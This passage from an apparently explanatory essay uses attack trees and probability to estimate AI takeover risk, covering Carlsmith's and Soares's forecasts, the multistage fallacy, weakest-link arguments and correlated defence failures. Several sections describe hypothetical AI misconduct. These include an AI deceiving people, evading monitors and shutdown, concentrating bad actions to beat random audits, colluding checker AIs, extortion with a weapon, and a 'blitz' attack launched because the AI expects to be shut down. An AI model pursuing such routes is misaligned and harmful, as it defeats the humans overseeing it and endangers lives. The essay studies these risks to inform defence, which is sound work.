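Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use costs to show why working upward from the leaves can fail when two branches share a leaf. In their example, an attacker has to reach two subgoals, one through step $a$ or $b$ and the other through $b$ or $c$. Steps $a$, $b$ and $c$ cost 3, 2 and 4. Working upward gives a cost of 2 for each subgoal, since $b$ is the cheaper option for both, and a total of 4. But the attacker only has to carry out $b$ once, so the true cost is 2.

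Probabilities go wrong in the same way. Suppose that a single leaf for skill at deceiving people, with an invented probability of 0.3, replaces both c2 and r2 in the example tree. Step-by-step calculation gives 0.51 for C, 0.496 for R and 3.0% for takeover. The correct method takes the two cases separately:

- If the AI can deceive people (0.3), it reaches both C and R.
- If it can't (0.7), it has to steal compute (0.3) and win by cyber attack or physical force (0.28), which together have a probability of 0.084.

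The AI therefore reaches both C and R with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.084 ≈ 0.359. Multiplying by 0.3 for E and 0.4 for I gives 4.3%. The step-by-step answer was too low because it multiplied in the chance of successful deception twice.

Shared steps can also make the answer too high. The original example tree has six minimal attacks, and applying the OR rule to them as if they were independent gives 4.1% instead of 3.0%. All six need E and I, so they often fail together. For example, if the AI can't evade detection, all six fail.

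A method that works for any tree adds up the probabilities of all the sets of leaves that reach the root:

$$P(\text{root}) = \sum_{A \,:\, f(A) = 1} \; \prod_{a \in A} p_a \prod_{a \notin A} (1 - p_a)$$

For the example tree, that means 21 of the 128 possible sets. Every extra leaf doubles the number of sets, so large trees need shortcuts. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use binary decision diagrams, which consider one leaf at a time and merge cases that lead to the same result, but these diagrams can also grow exponentially. The researchers prove that even finding the smallest successful attack on a tree with shared leaves is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large tree. This matters little for takeover, since a laptop can check all of the roughly one million sets for a tree with 20 leaves. Noticing that two boxes with different labels stand for the same skill is harder than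 checking the sets.

### Multiplying steps that aren't independent

Multiplication itself doesn't require independence. The chain rule of probability holds for any four events:

$$P(C, E, I, R) = P(C) \times P(E \mid C) \times P(I \mid C, E) \times P(R \mid C, E, I)$$

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the chance of one stage given that the earlier stages have succeeded. Multiplying the unconditional chances gives the right answer only if the stages are independent, because then success at the earlier stages doesn't change the chance of success at later ones.

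For the example tree, the analyst has to estimate R for an AI that already has its own hardware, has avoided shutdown and can keep itself supplied. Such an AI has shown considerable ability, so it probably has a better chance against human opponents than one that has done none of these things. If R were 0.8 (also an invented figure) instead of the illustrative 0.424, the chance of takeover would rise from 3.0% to 5.6%. Earlier success can also make a later stage harder. An AI that stole its compute may have left evidence, which would lower its chance at E below 0.3. Several stages can also depend on a common cause, such as how competent the defenders are.

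### Carlsmith and Soares on the same six premises

Some forecasts of AI catastrophe multiply the probabilities of a series of conditions, while others start from many separate ways to fail. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, calls a model conjunctive if a disaster requires several conditions together and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. It describes both as simplifications, since real disasters can involve a mixture of the two.

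The wiki's conjunctive example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which estimates the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. He multiplies the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the premises before it, as the chain rule requires.

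Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the result much too low. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave his own rough figures for the same premises:

| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 85% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
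| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion in total | 65% | 95% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **Product** | **about 5%** | **about 69%** |

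Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. His answer ranged from about 1% with low estimates for the premises to about 40% with high ones. He also considers the product a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

The third and fifth premises contribute most to the gap between 5% and 69%, though no single premise accounts for all of it. On the fifth, Carlsmith thinks people might contain misaligned AI even after a trillion dollars of damage, because frightening accidents can lead to bans, treaties and better safety practices. Soares thinks few AIs would be capable enough to do that much damage and still too weak to kill everyone, so a warning of that size probably won't come. He also expects governments to waste any warning they get, as he believes they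 did with COVID-19. Carlsmith replied that a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would provoke an extreme worldwide backlash. Soares agreed that it might, but considered that scenario too narrow to be likely. Carlsmith also said he was considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, because in most worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may go on to win.

### Is safety the conjunction?

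The wiki's example of a disjunctive argument is *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022), which puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In this model, it is survival that depends on a long chain of conditions. The state of the world has to give a careful organisation enough time and a workable plan. Researchers have to solve the technical alignment problem, and the organisation that builds AGI has to recognise a real solution, heed warning signs and avoid leaking the technology. Any one of these failures could be enough for ruin.

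A conjunctive model of ruin and a conjunctive model of survival can describe the same tree, because swapping AND and OR, as in the search for blocking sets, turns the attacker's tree into the defenders'. In the example tree, takeover looks conjunctive at the root, while safety looks conjunctive at R, where the defenders have to block all three routes. Both views give 3.0% with the same illustrative numbers.

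Carlsmith's argument also has an OR inside it. His fourth premise requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power destructively. Suppose that twenty developers deploy such systems and that each has an independent 95% chance of avoiding this kind of failure. The chance that at least one fails is 64%, close to Carlsmith's 65% for this premise. These numbers of developers and success rates are invented, but the example shows how preventing a single step in a conjunctive argument can require every developer to avoid failure.

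MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) also presents AI disaster as disjunctive, with many paths to disaster for every path to a good future. But the number of paths alone doesn't justify a high estimate. Ten independent paths with a 1% chance each give a combined chance of less than 10%. The combined chance is high only if at least one path is likely, or if there are a great many unlikely paths that don't all depend on the same thing.

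Multiplying the odds of each requirement for survival also gives too low a total if some of them aren't truly required. In his 2021 comments, Soares gave an example with three requirements: at least twenty years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Their product is 22.5%, though he said these weren't his own numbers. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without meeting all three. For instance, a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity were certain to survive with all three and had a 20% chance otherwise (a figure invented for this example), the total would be 38%. Soares partly agrees in his 2022 post, saying that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination. He also accepts that his requirements are correlated through humanity's general competence, which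 makes the chance of survival higher than the product of the separate chances, but he doesn't think humanity is very competent.

### The multistage fallacy

Soares's more general complaint about Carlsmith's method was the "multiple-stage fallacy", a name coined by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky for a way of making almost anything look improbable. The forecaster lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies the probabilities together. Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, but Trump won the nomination.

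Silver's likely mistake was setting the odds for the later stages too low, though one upset doesn't prove that 2% was the wrong estimate in advance. If Trump had already passed four stages, he was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and his odds at the fifth should have been much better than even. Yudkowsky, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), says forecasters may forget to use conditional probabilities, or may use them but fail to imagine how much the earlier successes would change their minds. They may also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And because people tend to choose middling probabilities, each additional stage lowers the product.

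In the example tree, I, the AI's ability to sustain power, hardware and labour, has an illustrative probability of 0.4. A cautious analyst might split I into those three parts and give each 0.5 because nobody knows the true values. That would lower I to 0.125 and the chance of takeover from 3.0% to 0.9%, without any new evidence about AI. For the three parts to multiply to the original 0.4, each would need a conditional probability of about 0.74.

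Soares applied this criticism to Carlsmith. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at each of $n$ steps will end up near 1 in $2^n$, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two. Carlsmith had anticipated the problem and included a three-premise version of his argument, which also came to about 5%, but this is weak reassurance because he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent. He had also rephrased the premises in terms of survival, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares pointed out that this version joins its premises with OR, so middling guesses push the estimated chance of survival towards 63 in 64. He recommended comparing a conjunctive case for catastrophe with a conjunctive case for survival.

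Kaufman defends multiplying the probabilities of each step. Yudkowsky had singled out his estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future doctors can revive someone frozen after death. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities, though he said so only in a footnote, and that he saw no other likely route to revival. He argues that breaking a forecast into steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a plan to go more smoothly than it will. Businesses regularly estimate how many customers will complete each step towards a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the final number. But those businesses can observe many customers at every step, and nobody has observed an AI takeover.

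Carlsmith adds that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go right for its conclusion to be true. His example is the claim that on New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Refusing to multiply those chances would be a serious mistake. He thinks the skill is in dividing an argument where it naturally divides, so that the premises show its real requirements and any connections between them.

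Subdividing an OR-node can create the opposite bias. Suppose an analyst splits cyber attack, which has an illustrative probability of 0.2 in the example tree, into five kinds of attack and gives each a probability of 0.1 to avoid dismissing any. If the five are independent, the probability of cyber attack rises to 0.41 and that of takeover rises from 3.0% to 4.0%. An analyst can catch both errors by estimating a node both as a whole and from its parts, and explaining any difference.

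### What the forecasts include

The example tree's 3.0% isn't comparable with Carlsmith's 5% or Soares's 90%. The tree assumes that someone builds and deploys such systems and that the systems seek power destructively. Carlsmith's first four premises cover these assumptions, and their probabilities alone multiply to 13.5%. His sixth premise is that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which doesn't affect whether a takeover succeeds.

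Carlsmith's fifth premise, at 40%, is the closest match to the example tree. But it counts the combined effect of every misaligned system, and it assumes that AI has already done damage on the scale of a trillion dollars. An AI that has done that much damage has presumably completed some of the tree's stages.

Soares's 2022 list stops before the takeover attempt begins. A commenter objected that the post never states as a premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. He cited the board game Go, in which only about a year passed between AI's first win against a human professional and the last human win against the best AI. Go has fixed rules and doesn't depend on infrastructure such as power stations, so this is better evidence about how fast AI can improve than about whether it could win a war.

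In a tree like the example, four equally likely, independent stages would each need about an 80% chance to produce Carlsmith's 40% estimate for the fifth premise, and about a 99% chance to produce Soares's 95%.

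## Does an attacker really need only one open route?

Some people who expect a superintelligent AI to win see little point in multiplying the odds of each stage. They argue that the AI needs only one undefended route, so a partial defence is worth little. Part of this weakest-link claim is true by logic alone, and the rest depends on what the AI's routes have in common.

### The case for the claim

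Suppose a superintelligent AI could take over by hacking, by persuasion, by engineering a disease, or by some method that nobody has thought of. A defence against one of these does little against the others. Better network security doesn't stop a pathogen, for example. A competent planner will choose the method where the defenders are weakest, so improving their best protection may achieve nothing, just as a longer PGP key doesn't stop an attacker who has an easier way to read the message.

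Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, ask whether AI systems that do what their owners intend could protect people from AI systems that try to take over. They favour a "Swiss cheese" defence, in which several imperfect layers cover one another's weaknesses. But they warn that this defence fails completely if the attacker can win in just one domain that is "sufficient for takeover", which they call the single domain theorem. Their candidate domains include hacking, manipulation, long-term planning and inventing new technology.

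They also think the defending AI is at a disadvantage because it must obey the law, while its opponent can steal money and break into servers. A lawful defender may have more money, public trust and help from the authorities, which partly offsets this disadvantage.

### What makes a domain sufficient?

The theorem is true by definition, because a domain is sufficient for takeover only if an AI that wins there takes over. Whether any such domain exists remains an open question. In the example tree, winning in the domain would have to complete all four stages. Hacking could give the AI stolen compute and a way to beat its opponents, and might also help it hide. But hacking would not replace a burnt-out transformer, so an AI that won every contest in cyberspace would still need people or robots to maintain its power supply.

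Barten and Martin illustrate the theorem with a hypothetical AI that escapes from its training environment and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. The AI then fires the weapon and threatens to fire again unless people obey. These steps are joined by AND, so all of them must succeed, and they require skill at manipulation as well as at escaping. Barten and Martin acknowledge that defenders could prevent the takeover by interrupting the sequence.

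Still, extortion may be the best candidate for a sufficient domain. People who believed the threat would leave the AI switched on, keep supplying it with electricity and stop resisting, so one success would achieve E, I and R together. The AI would still need compute, but if the example tree included this route as an alternative to achieving those three stages separately, with an invented probability of 0.2, the illustrative chance of takeover would rise from 3.0% to 14.0%.

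The threat would also have to work indefinitely. The AI would need to avoid discovery until it had the weapon, like any other attacker. After that, people would have strong reason to look for the weapon and the hardware that controlled it, and the AI would have to notice each attempt in time. Extortion could plausibly give an AI some weeks or months, but it is much less clear that extortion could secure permanent control.

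### The same tree as an OR and as an AND

Any attack tree can be rewritten as an OR over its minimal attacks, a form that Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues identify with the minimal disjunctive normal form in logic. The weakest-link claim is right insofar as one complete minimal attack is enough, whatever the tree looks like.

But the same tree also flattens into an AND over its blocking sets:

$$f(A) = \bigwedge_{B} \; \bigvee_{b \in B} [b \in A]$$

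Here $B$ runs over the blocking sets. The attacker needs at least one leaf from every blocking set. If he misses all the leaves in any one set, he fails by definition. Conversely, if he fails, the leaves he missed were enough to stop him, so they include a whole blocking set.

The formula for the thief who wants a PIN, $n \lor (t \land p)$, can be rewritten as $(n \lor t) \land (n \lor p)$. The example tree is already an AND of ORs like this, with one blocking set for each of its four stages.

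So in every attempt, either the AI completes at least one attack and succeeds, or at least one set is fully blocked and the AI fails. With the illustrative numbers, the probability that at least one of the four blocking sets is fully blocked is 97.0%, which leaves the AI a 3.0% chance of success.

### When the routes share a stage

Since both statements are true of every tree, neither shows who has the advantage. The weakest-link claim adds an assumption, which is that the routes share no stage and the defenders must therefore close each one separately. The example tree shows how much depends on this. Suppose that overcoming human opposition were all a takeover required, so that R was the whole tree. The same invented numbers then give very different results:

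| | R alone | Full example tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of success (illustrative) | 42.4% | 3.0% |
| Minimal attacks | three, with one leaf each | six, with four leaves each |
| Blocking sets | one, with three leaves | four, two of which have one leaf |

In the first tree, the AI needs one leaf and the defenders have to block three. In the second, the AI needs four leaves, and the defenders can stop it by blocking either E or I.

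Even when the routes share nothing, partial defence can be worth a good deal. If R is the whole tree and the AI can try every route, closing off cyber attack lowers its illustrative chance from 42.4% to 28.0%, and closing off persuasion as well lowers it to 10.0%. Partial defence achieves little if a remaining route is almost certain to work. If physical force had a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.1, closing the other two routes would lower the AI's chance only from 96.8% to 95%. It can also achieve nothing against an AI that must commit to a single route. Cyber attack and persuasion both have an illustrative probability of 0.2, so an AI that can't use one simply uses the other. (Such contests have their own economics, which affects how a defender should divide a budget.)

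Security analysts count minimal attacks. *How hard can it be?* (2024) advises defenders that attacks with few steps are the main threats and that a system with many minimal attacks may be especially vulnerable. One of its trees describes how the intruders in Wocao, a real hacking campaign, could first get into a network. It has three minimal attacks, two with one step and one with two steps. The three share no steps, so defenders have to block at least three steps to stop them all.

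The number of attacks is a poor guide to the attacker's odds when attacks share steps, though. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) describes two minimal attacks for stealing money from a vault. Both include the same step, so blocking it stops both. Similarly, a superintelligent AI might discover a thousand new ways to defeat human opposition, but they would all still need electricity. If new routes made both C and R certain in the example tree, the AI's illustrative chance would rise to 12%, the product of E and I. To exceed that, the AI would have to improve its odds at E or I, or find a plan that avoids one of them.

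### The defender's dilemma and the intruder's dilemma

Network security specialists call their version of this argument the "defender's dilemma", which is also the title of a RAND report by Libicki, Ablon and Webb. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, describes the dilemma as the problem that an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise a whole organisation. He adds an "intruder's dilemma", in which the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to begin a response.

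Staying hidden is therefore an AND-node for the intruder. Suppose, for illustration, that each machine he breaks into has an independent 2% chance of giving him away. If he breaks into 100 machines, the chance that at least one gives him away is 87%. Bejtlich likewise says that bigger incidents are easier to notice, and a takeover would be a very big one. The main limitation, he adds, is that defenders can detect only what they can see, and a security team often doesn't control the computers it is supposed to watch. Even if defenders notice an intruder, they still have to respond in time to stop him.

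Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, go further and conclude that intruders who must complete several phases have no inherent advantage over defenders. They worked at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin and adapted the military "kill chain", the series of steps needed to find and strike a target, to divide an intrusion into seven phases. The intruder researches a target, builds a malicious file, delivers it, triggers it, installs a lasting way in, opens a channel for remote control and finally carries out the goal of the attack. They argue that "just one mitigation breaks the chain" because the intruder must complete all seven phases.

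Three intrusion attempts from one campaign illustrate this. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered that the attack contained a "zero-day", an exploit new to them that they had no defence against. In March the intruders reused the exploit but packaged and delivered it differently, which got them past the earlier defences at those phases. They still failed because the defenders had a mitigation at another phase, and the exploit was of no use while any other part of the plan failed. By June the defenders had protection at most phases.

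The March attempt also shows a weakness in the kill-chain slogan. A mitigation breaks the chain only if it blocks every route through its phase, and the intruders had found another way to deliver their file. Each phase is a stage with routes inside it. People who cite the defender's dilemma are usually thinking about the routes, while those who cite the kill chain are thinking about the stages. Hutchins and colleagues also expect intruders to keep trying and adapting, so one successful defence may not be enough.

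*C2* (Guido, 2014), a post to a security mailing list, objects to the defender's dilemma for a different reason. Attackers have limited resources, so they can't invest equally in every route and have to choose the methods that work most often. Guido was promoting a product meant to force such choices on attackers, but the point is sound for human intruders. It is weaker for an AI that can run thousands of copies of itself and assign some to each route, although more activity would give defenders more to notice.

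### What if nobody can block the leaf?

A one-leaf blocking set doesn't help defenders who can't block that leaf. Suppose a superintelligence were certain to evade detection and shutdown and to keep itself supplied. Both one-leaf sets in the example tree would then be useless, and the AI's illustrative chance would rise from 3.0% to 24.6%. If it were also certain to obtain compute, its chance would be 42.4%, the same as if R were the whole tree. The weakest-link claim would then be right about the structure, because the shared stages would no longer stop the AI.

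In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), Carlsmith argues that the main difficulty in blocking every route to AI takeover is "superhuman strategies", plans for gaining power that humans either couldn't have devised or couldn't recognise as dangerous while the AI carried them out. Defenders can't deliberately close a route they can't think of, and they can't interrupt a plan that looks harmless until it is complete. He considers such strategies the central reason people who work on AI alignment have traditionally doubted "AI boxing", the idea of keeping a powerful AI safely confined.

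A plan that humans couldn't have devised adds a new route to the tree, and if that route belongs under R, the AI must still get through the other three stages. A plan that humans can't recognise weakens the argument for safety more, because it raises the AI's chance of success at E, the stage that every route in the example tree shares.

Carlsmith describes further problems that would remain even if defenders could recognise a bad action when they checked it. Checking every action may take too many resources. If defenders check a random 1% of an AI's actions and the AI needs only ten actions to succeed, there is about a 90% chance that they check none of the ten. A check may also come too late if the AI concentrates its bad actions in a short burst. The AI may work against the checks, and AI systems that help with the checking may deliberately approve bad actions. And because researchers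 understand so little of what happens inside these systems, they can't simply look there for a takeover plan.

He thinks defenders could in principle limit a superintelligence's options by making its environment secure enough, but he expects this to require superhuman help, perhaps from many weaker or more specialised AI systems that people have better reason to trust. Limiting its abilities wouldn't work, because a system that lacked them would no longer be a superintelligence. He is more hopeful about systems that are only roughly as capable as humans, since they have fewer plans that humans would fail to recognise.

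Sometimes defenders could block a leaf but won't. *Takeover Not Required*, a MIRI essay that represents only its author's views, argues that people will willingly put AI in charge of important systems and then find it too disruptive to take control back. Sotala makes a similar argument. According to the essay, when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so people voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead. The essay argues that people who wouldn't accept a two-minute blackout won't agree to switch off an AI that runs their hospitals, particularly while experts disagree about whether it is dangerous.

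A tribute is a poor test of what people would do to save their lives, as the author partly concedes. The argument is also stronger for an AI that a whole economy depends on than for a new one that a single company can turn off on its own. But the argument does show that physical access to a switch doesn't make {E} a reliable blocking set if nobody will accept the consequences of using it.

Carlsmith also gives a reason to value defences that leave some routes open. An AI chooses between its best way of going rogue and its best alternative, so making success less likely can change its choice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 10. If it cares only about the average result, it will attempt a takeover when its chance of success is above 10%. A defence that lowers the chance from 12% to 8% prevents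 the attempt without completely closing any route. The effect disappears if the AI expects to gain nothing by cooperating, for example because its developer is about to replace it.

### A different root can need fewer stages

People who disagree about the weakest-link claim may have different disasters in mind. Takeover has to last, whereas an AI that aims only to kill a great many people can do without stage I. It might also attack from its developer's own computers, so it may not need separate compute, and it has to avoid being stopped only until the damage is done. Removing stages from the example tree one at a time shows how quickly the protection disappears:

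| Stages that the root requires | AI's chance of success (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| C, E, I and R | 3.0% |
| C, E and R | 7.4% |
| E and R | 12.7% |
| R | 42.4% |

The table keeps all the invented numbers the same to isolate the effect of the structure. A real tree for mass destruction would need new numbers, because killing many people is a different task from overcoming organised opposition. It would probably still include some version of E, since even a quick attack takes preparation that somebody could notice.

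The "blitz" scenario in Barten and Martin combines mass destruction with an attempted takeover. The AI is superhuman at some things, such as hacking, but weak at long-term strategy. It attacks early because it expects its developer to shut it down or because it overestimates its chances. It sabotages power, finance and communications, tries to get someone to make dangerous pathogens, and blackmails people on a large scale. It tries to consolidate its position only afterwards, using payments or threats to get people to build robots for it. The early attacks could kill millions even if the consolidation failed, so the same events could count as a success in an attack tree for mass destruction but not in one for takeover.

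A domain can therefore be nearly sufficient for one root but far from sufficient for another. Barten and Martin judge that biological weapons currently favour the attacker strongly and cyber attacks moderately, though they describe these assessments as speculative. A sufficiently deadly pathogen might be nearly all an AI needed for mass killing. But the pathogen would also kill the people who run the power stations, which would make I harder for an AI that wanted to rule, unless it already had robots to replace them.

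The root must also specify whose success counts. The example tree covers takeover by one particular AI. To cover takeover by any AI, the tree needs an OR-node above the four stages, with a separate copy of the tree below it for each AI. If twenty AIs each make one independent attempt with the illustrative 3.0% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 45%. Blocking E for one AI doesn't hinder the other nineteen unless the same defence works against them all, in which case the attempts are not independent.

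## What changes when defences fail together?

Defences fail together when they depend on the same thing. For example, an AI that is far more capable than its developer realises might fool the monitors, break into outside servers and win over politicians. A fact that makes several defences fail, or hold, together is a common cause. It correlates the attacker's steps, so success at one makes success at the others more likely. Even if the odds of each step stay the same, correlation raises the attacker's chances at an AND-node, where every step must succeed, and lowers them at an OR-node, where one success is enough.

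### Why the two gates respond in opposite ways

In an invented example, an AI has a 30% chance of success at each of four steps. If the steps are independent, it has a 0.8% chance of completing all four and a 76% chance of completing at least one.

Now suppose that one hidden fact affects every step. With probability 0.25, the AI outclasses all the defences and has a 0.9 chance at each step. Otherwise it has a 0.1 chance at each. The average is still 0.3, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, so an analyst who studied the steps one at a time would write exactly the same numbers on the tree. Within each of the two cases the steps are independent, so the analyst can calculate each case separately and then weight it by its probability:

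$$P(\text{AND}) = 0.25 \times 0.9^4 + 0.75 \times 0.1^4 \approx 0.164$$

$$P(\text{OR}) = 0.25 \times (1 - 0.1^4) + 0.75 \times (1 - 0.9^4) \approx 0.508$$

| Illustrative chance of success | Independent steps | Steps that share a hidden fact |
|---|---|---|
| All four steps required (AND) | 0.8% | 16.4% |
| Any one step is enough (OR) | 76.0% | 50.8% |

An AND-node with four steps gives the defenders four chances to stop the AI. When the steps are independent, the AI needs separate luck at each one. With the hidden fact, its success depends mostly on whether it outclasses the defences. If it does, it completes all four steps about two times in three, and this case accounts for nearly all of the 16.4% chance of success. An AI that doesn't outclass the defences completes all four only once in 10,000 attempts.

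The chain rule gives the same answer. The AI's chance of success at the first step is 0.3, but each success is evidence that it outclasses the defences, so its chance rises to 0.70 at the second step, 0.87 at the third and 0.90 at the fourth. Yudkowsky accuses forecasters of leaving out this updating when they multiply a list of stages.

Extra steps therefore add little protection. A fifth step of the same kind would cut the chance from 0.8% to 0.2% if the steps were independent, but only from 16.4% to 14.8% with the hidden fact. With ten steps, the chance would be about 6 in a million if they were independent and 8.7% with the hidden fact.

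When defences fail together, four routes at an OR-node give the AI fewer than four independent chances. An extra route helps only when the others fail. If the AI outclasses the defences, all four routes succeed, but it needs only one. If it doesn't outclass them, all four fail about two times in three.

A defence can also be more likely to hold when another fails. Defenders with only one good response team, for example, may leave one part of the system exposed whenever they protect another. The AI then tends to fail at one step when it succeeds at another, which lowers its chance of success at an AND-node and raises it at an OR-node.

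### How far can dependence move the odds?

Even an analyst who knows nothing about how the steps affect one another can put limits on the answer. For steps with success probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, these limits, known as the Fréchet bounds, hold under any dependence:

$$\max\left(0,\; \textstyle\sum p_i - (n-1)\right) \;\le\; P(\text{AND}) \;\le\; \min p_i$$

$$\max p_i \;\le\; P(\text{OR}) \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \textstyle\sum p_i\right)$$

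The upper limit for an AND-node holds because the AI can't complete every step more often than it completes the hardest one. The lower limit comes from adding up the chances of failure. If two steps each fail 10% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is no more than 20%, so both succeed at least 80% of the time. An OR-node's chance of success is at least that of its best route and at most the sum of its routes' chances. It reaches that sum only if no two routes ever succeed on the same occasion.

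If the seven invented leaf values in the example tree are held fixed, C can be anywhere from 40% to 70% and R anywhere from 20% to 50%. The chance of takeover can be anywhere from 0% to 30%, with the upper limit set by the value of E. The earlier figure of 3.0% assumes independence, and an analyst can't determine from the leaf values alone whether it is too high or too low.

The chance of takeover is zero, the bottom of that range, if, for instance, the AI evades detection only when it can't keep itself supplied. It reaches 30%, the top, only if the other three stages succeed every time the AI evades detection and the routes under R succeed on different occasions, so that one fills in when another fails. Defenders therefore fare worst when success is correlated between stages but not between the routes inside a stage. If all seven leaves were correlated as strongly as their values allow,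 the illustrative chance would be 20%, because R would then be no more likely to succeed than its best single route.

Assuming a specific common cause narrows the range. Suppose the AI outclasses the defences with probability 0.25, and that every leaf value in the tree doubles if it does and falls by a third if it doesn't, which leaves the averages unchanged. C falls from 58% to 54% and R from 42.4% to 40.2%, because alternative routes help the AI less when they tend to fail together. But the four stages also tend to succeed together, and in this tree that effect is larger, so the illustrative chance of takeover rises from 3.0% to 8.4%.

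### Nuclear engineers and the beta factor

Nuclear engineers had to confront this problem early because their plants depend on backups. On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where electrical cables passed through a wall. The flame ignited the foam seal, and the fire damaged more than 1,600 cables. Cables for safety systems that were supposed to back one another up ran through the same space, so one reactor lost its emergency core cooling. The operators used other pumps to keep the core covered with water.

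The simplest way to include such events in a fault tree is the beta factor, written $\beta$. It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which disables all its backups as well. If each of $n$ identical components fails with probability $q$, then roughly:

$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta q + \left((1-\beta)\,q\right)^n$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pump fails to start one time in 100 and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Two independent pumps would both fail once in 10,000 attempts, but with the common cause they both fail about once in 925. If there were a third pump, all three would fail once in a million attempts if they were independent, but about once in 1,000 with the common cause. The term $\beta q$ contains no $n$, so no number of identical backups can reduce it.

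The beta factor is crude because it assumes that a failure disables either one component or the whole group. Engineers can estimate it from the operating records of pumps and generators, but nobody has such records for the defences in a takeover tree. The formula is still useful because it focuses on the share of failures that the layers of defence have in common, which usually matters more than the number of layers once a developer has three or four.

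### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

Engineers can deal with a fire by moving the cables apart, but people's mistakes are harder to separate. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested a method in which separate programmers write several versions of a program from one specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The method assumes that programs written independently will also fail independently.

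Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more. Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

They did not fail independently, though. Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Based on the published failure rates, independent programs would have done so only about 126 times. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, including two on which eight failed, but independence predicts less than one such test in the million.

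Some of the shared mistakes were simple in hindsight. The programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The students' shared background doesn't easily explain the pattern, since the common faults involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

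Knight and Leveson tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and they caution that the result may not extend to other software. They conclude only that a system with multiple versions may be less reliable than predicted by a calculation that assumes independent failures, not that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it.

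*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, argues that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail, because such failures are too rare to count. The same applies to any claim that several safeguards together make AI takeover a one-in-a-billion event, because nobody could run enough trials to check it.

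Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun trying this. But the programs written by 27 people at two universities shared many mistakes, so programs written by copies of one model would probably share at least as many.

### Do AI safety techniques share their weaknesses?

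Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask a similar question about alignment techniques, the methods developers use to give AI systems safe aims and behaviour. Many researchers favour defence in depth, the idea behind the Swiss cheese defence, in which catastrophe occurs only if every layer fails. In Dung and Mai's example, ten layers each fail 10% of the time. If the layers are independent, all ten fail together one time in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so ten layers give no more protection than one.

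Even a modest common cause removes most of the benefit of having many layers. With a beta factor of 0.1, the ten layers would all fail together about 1% of the time, no better than two independent layers.

To find out how much real techniques have in common, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that might make a technique fail:

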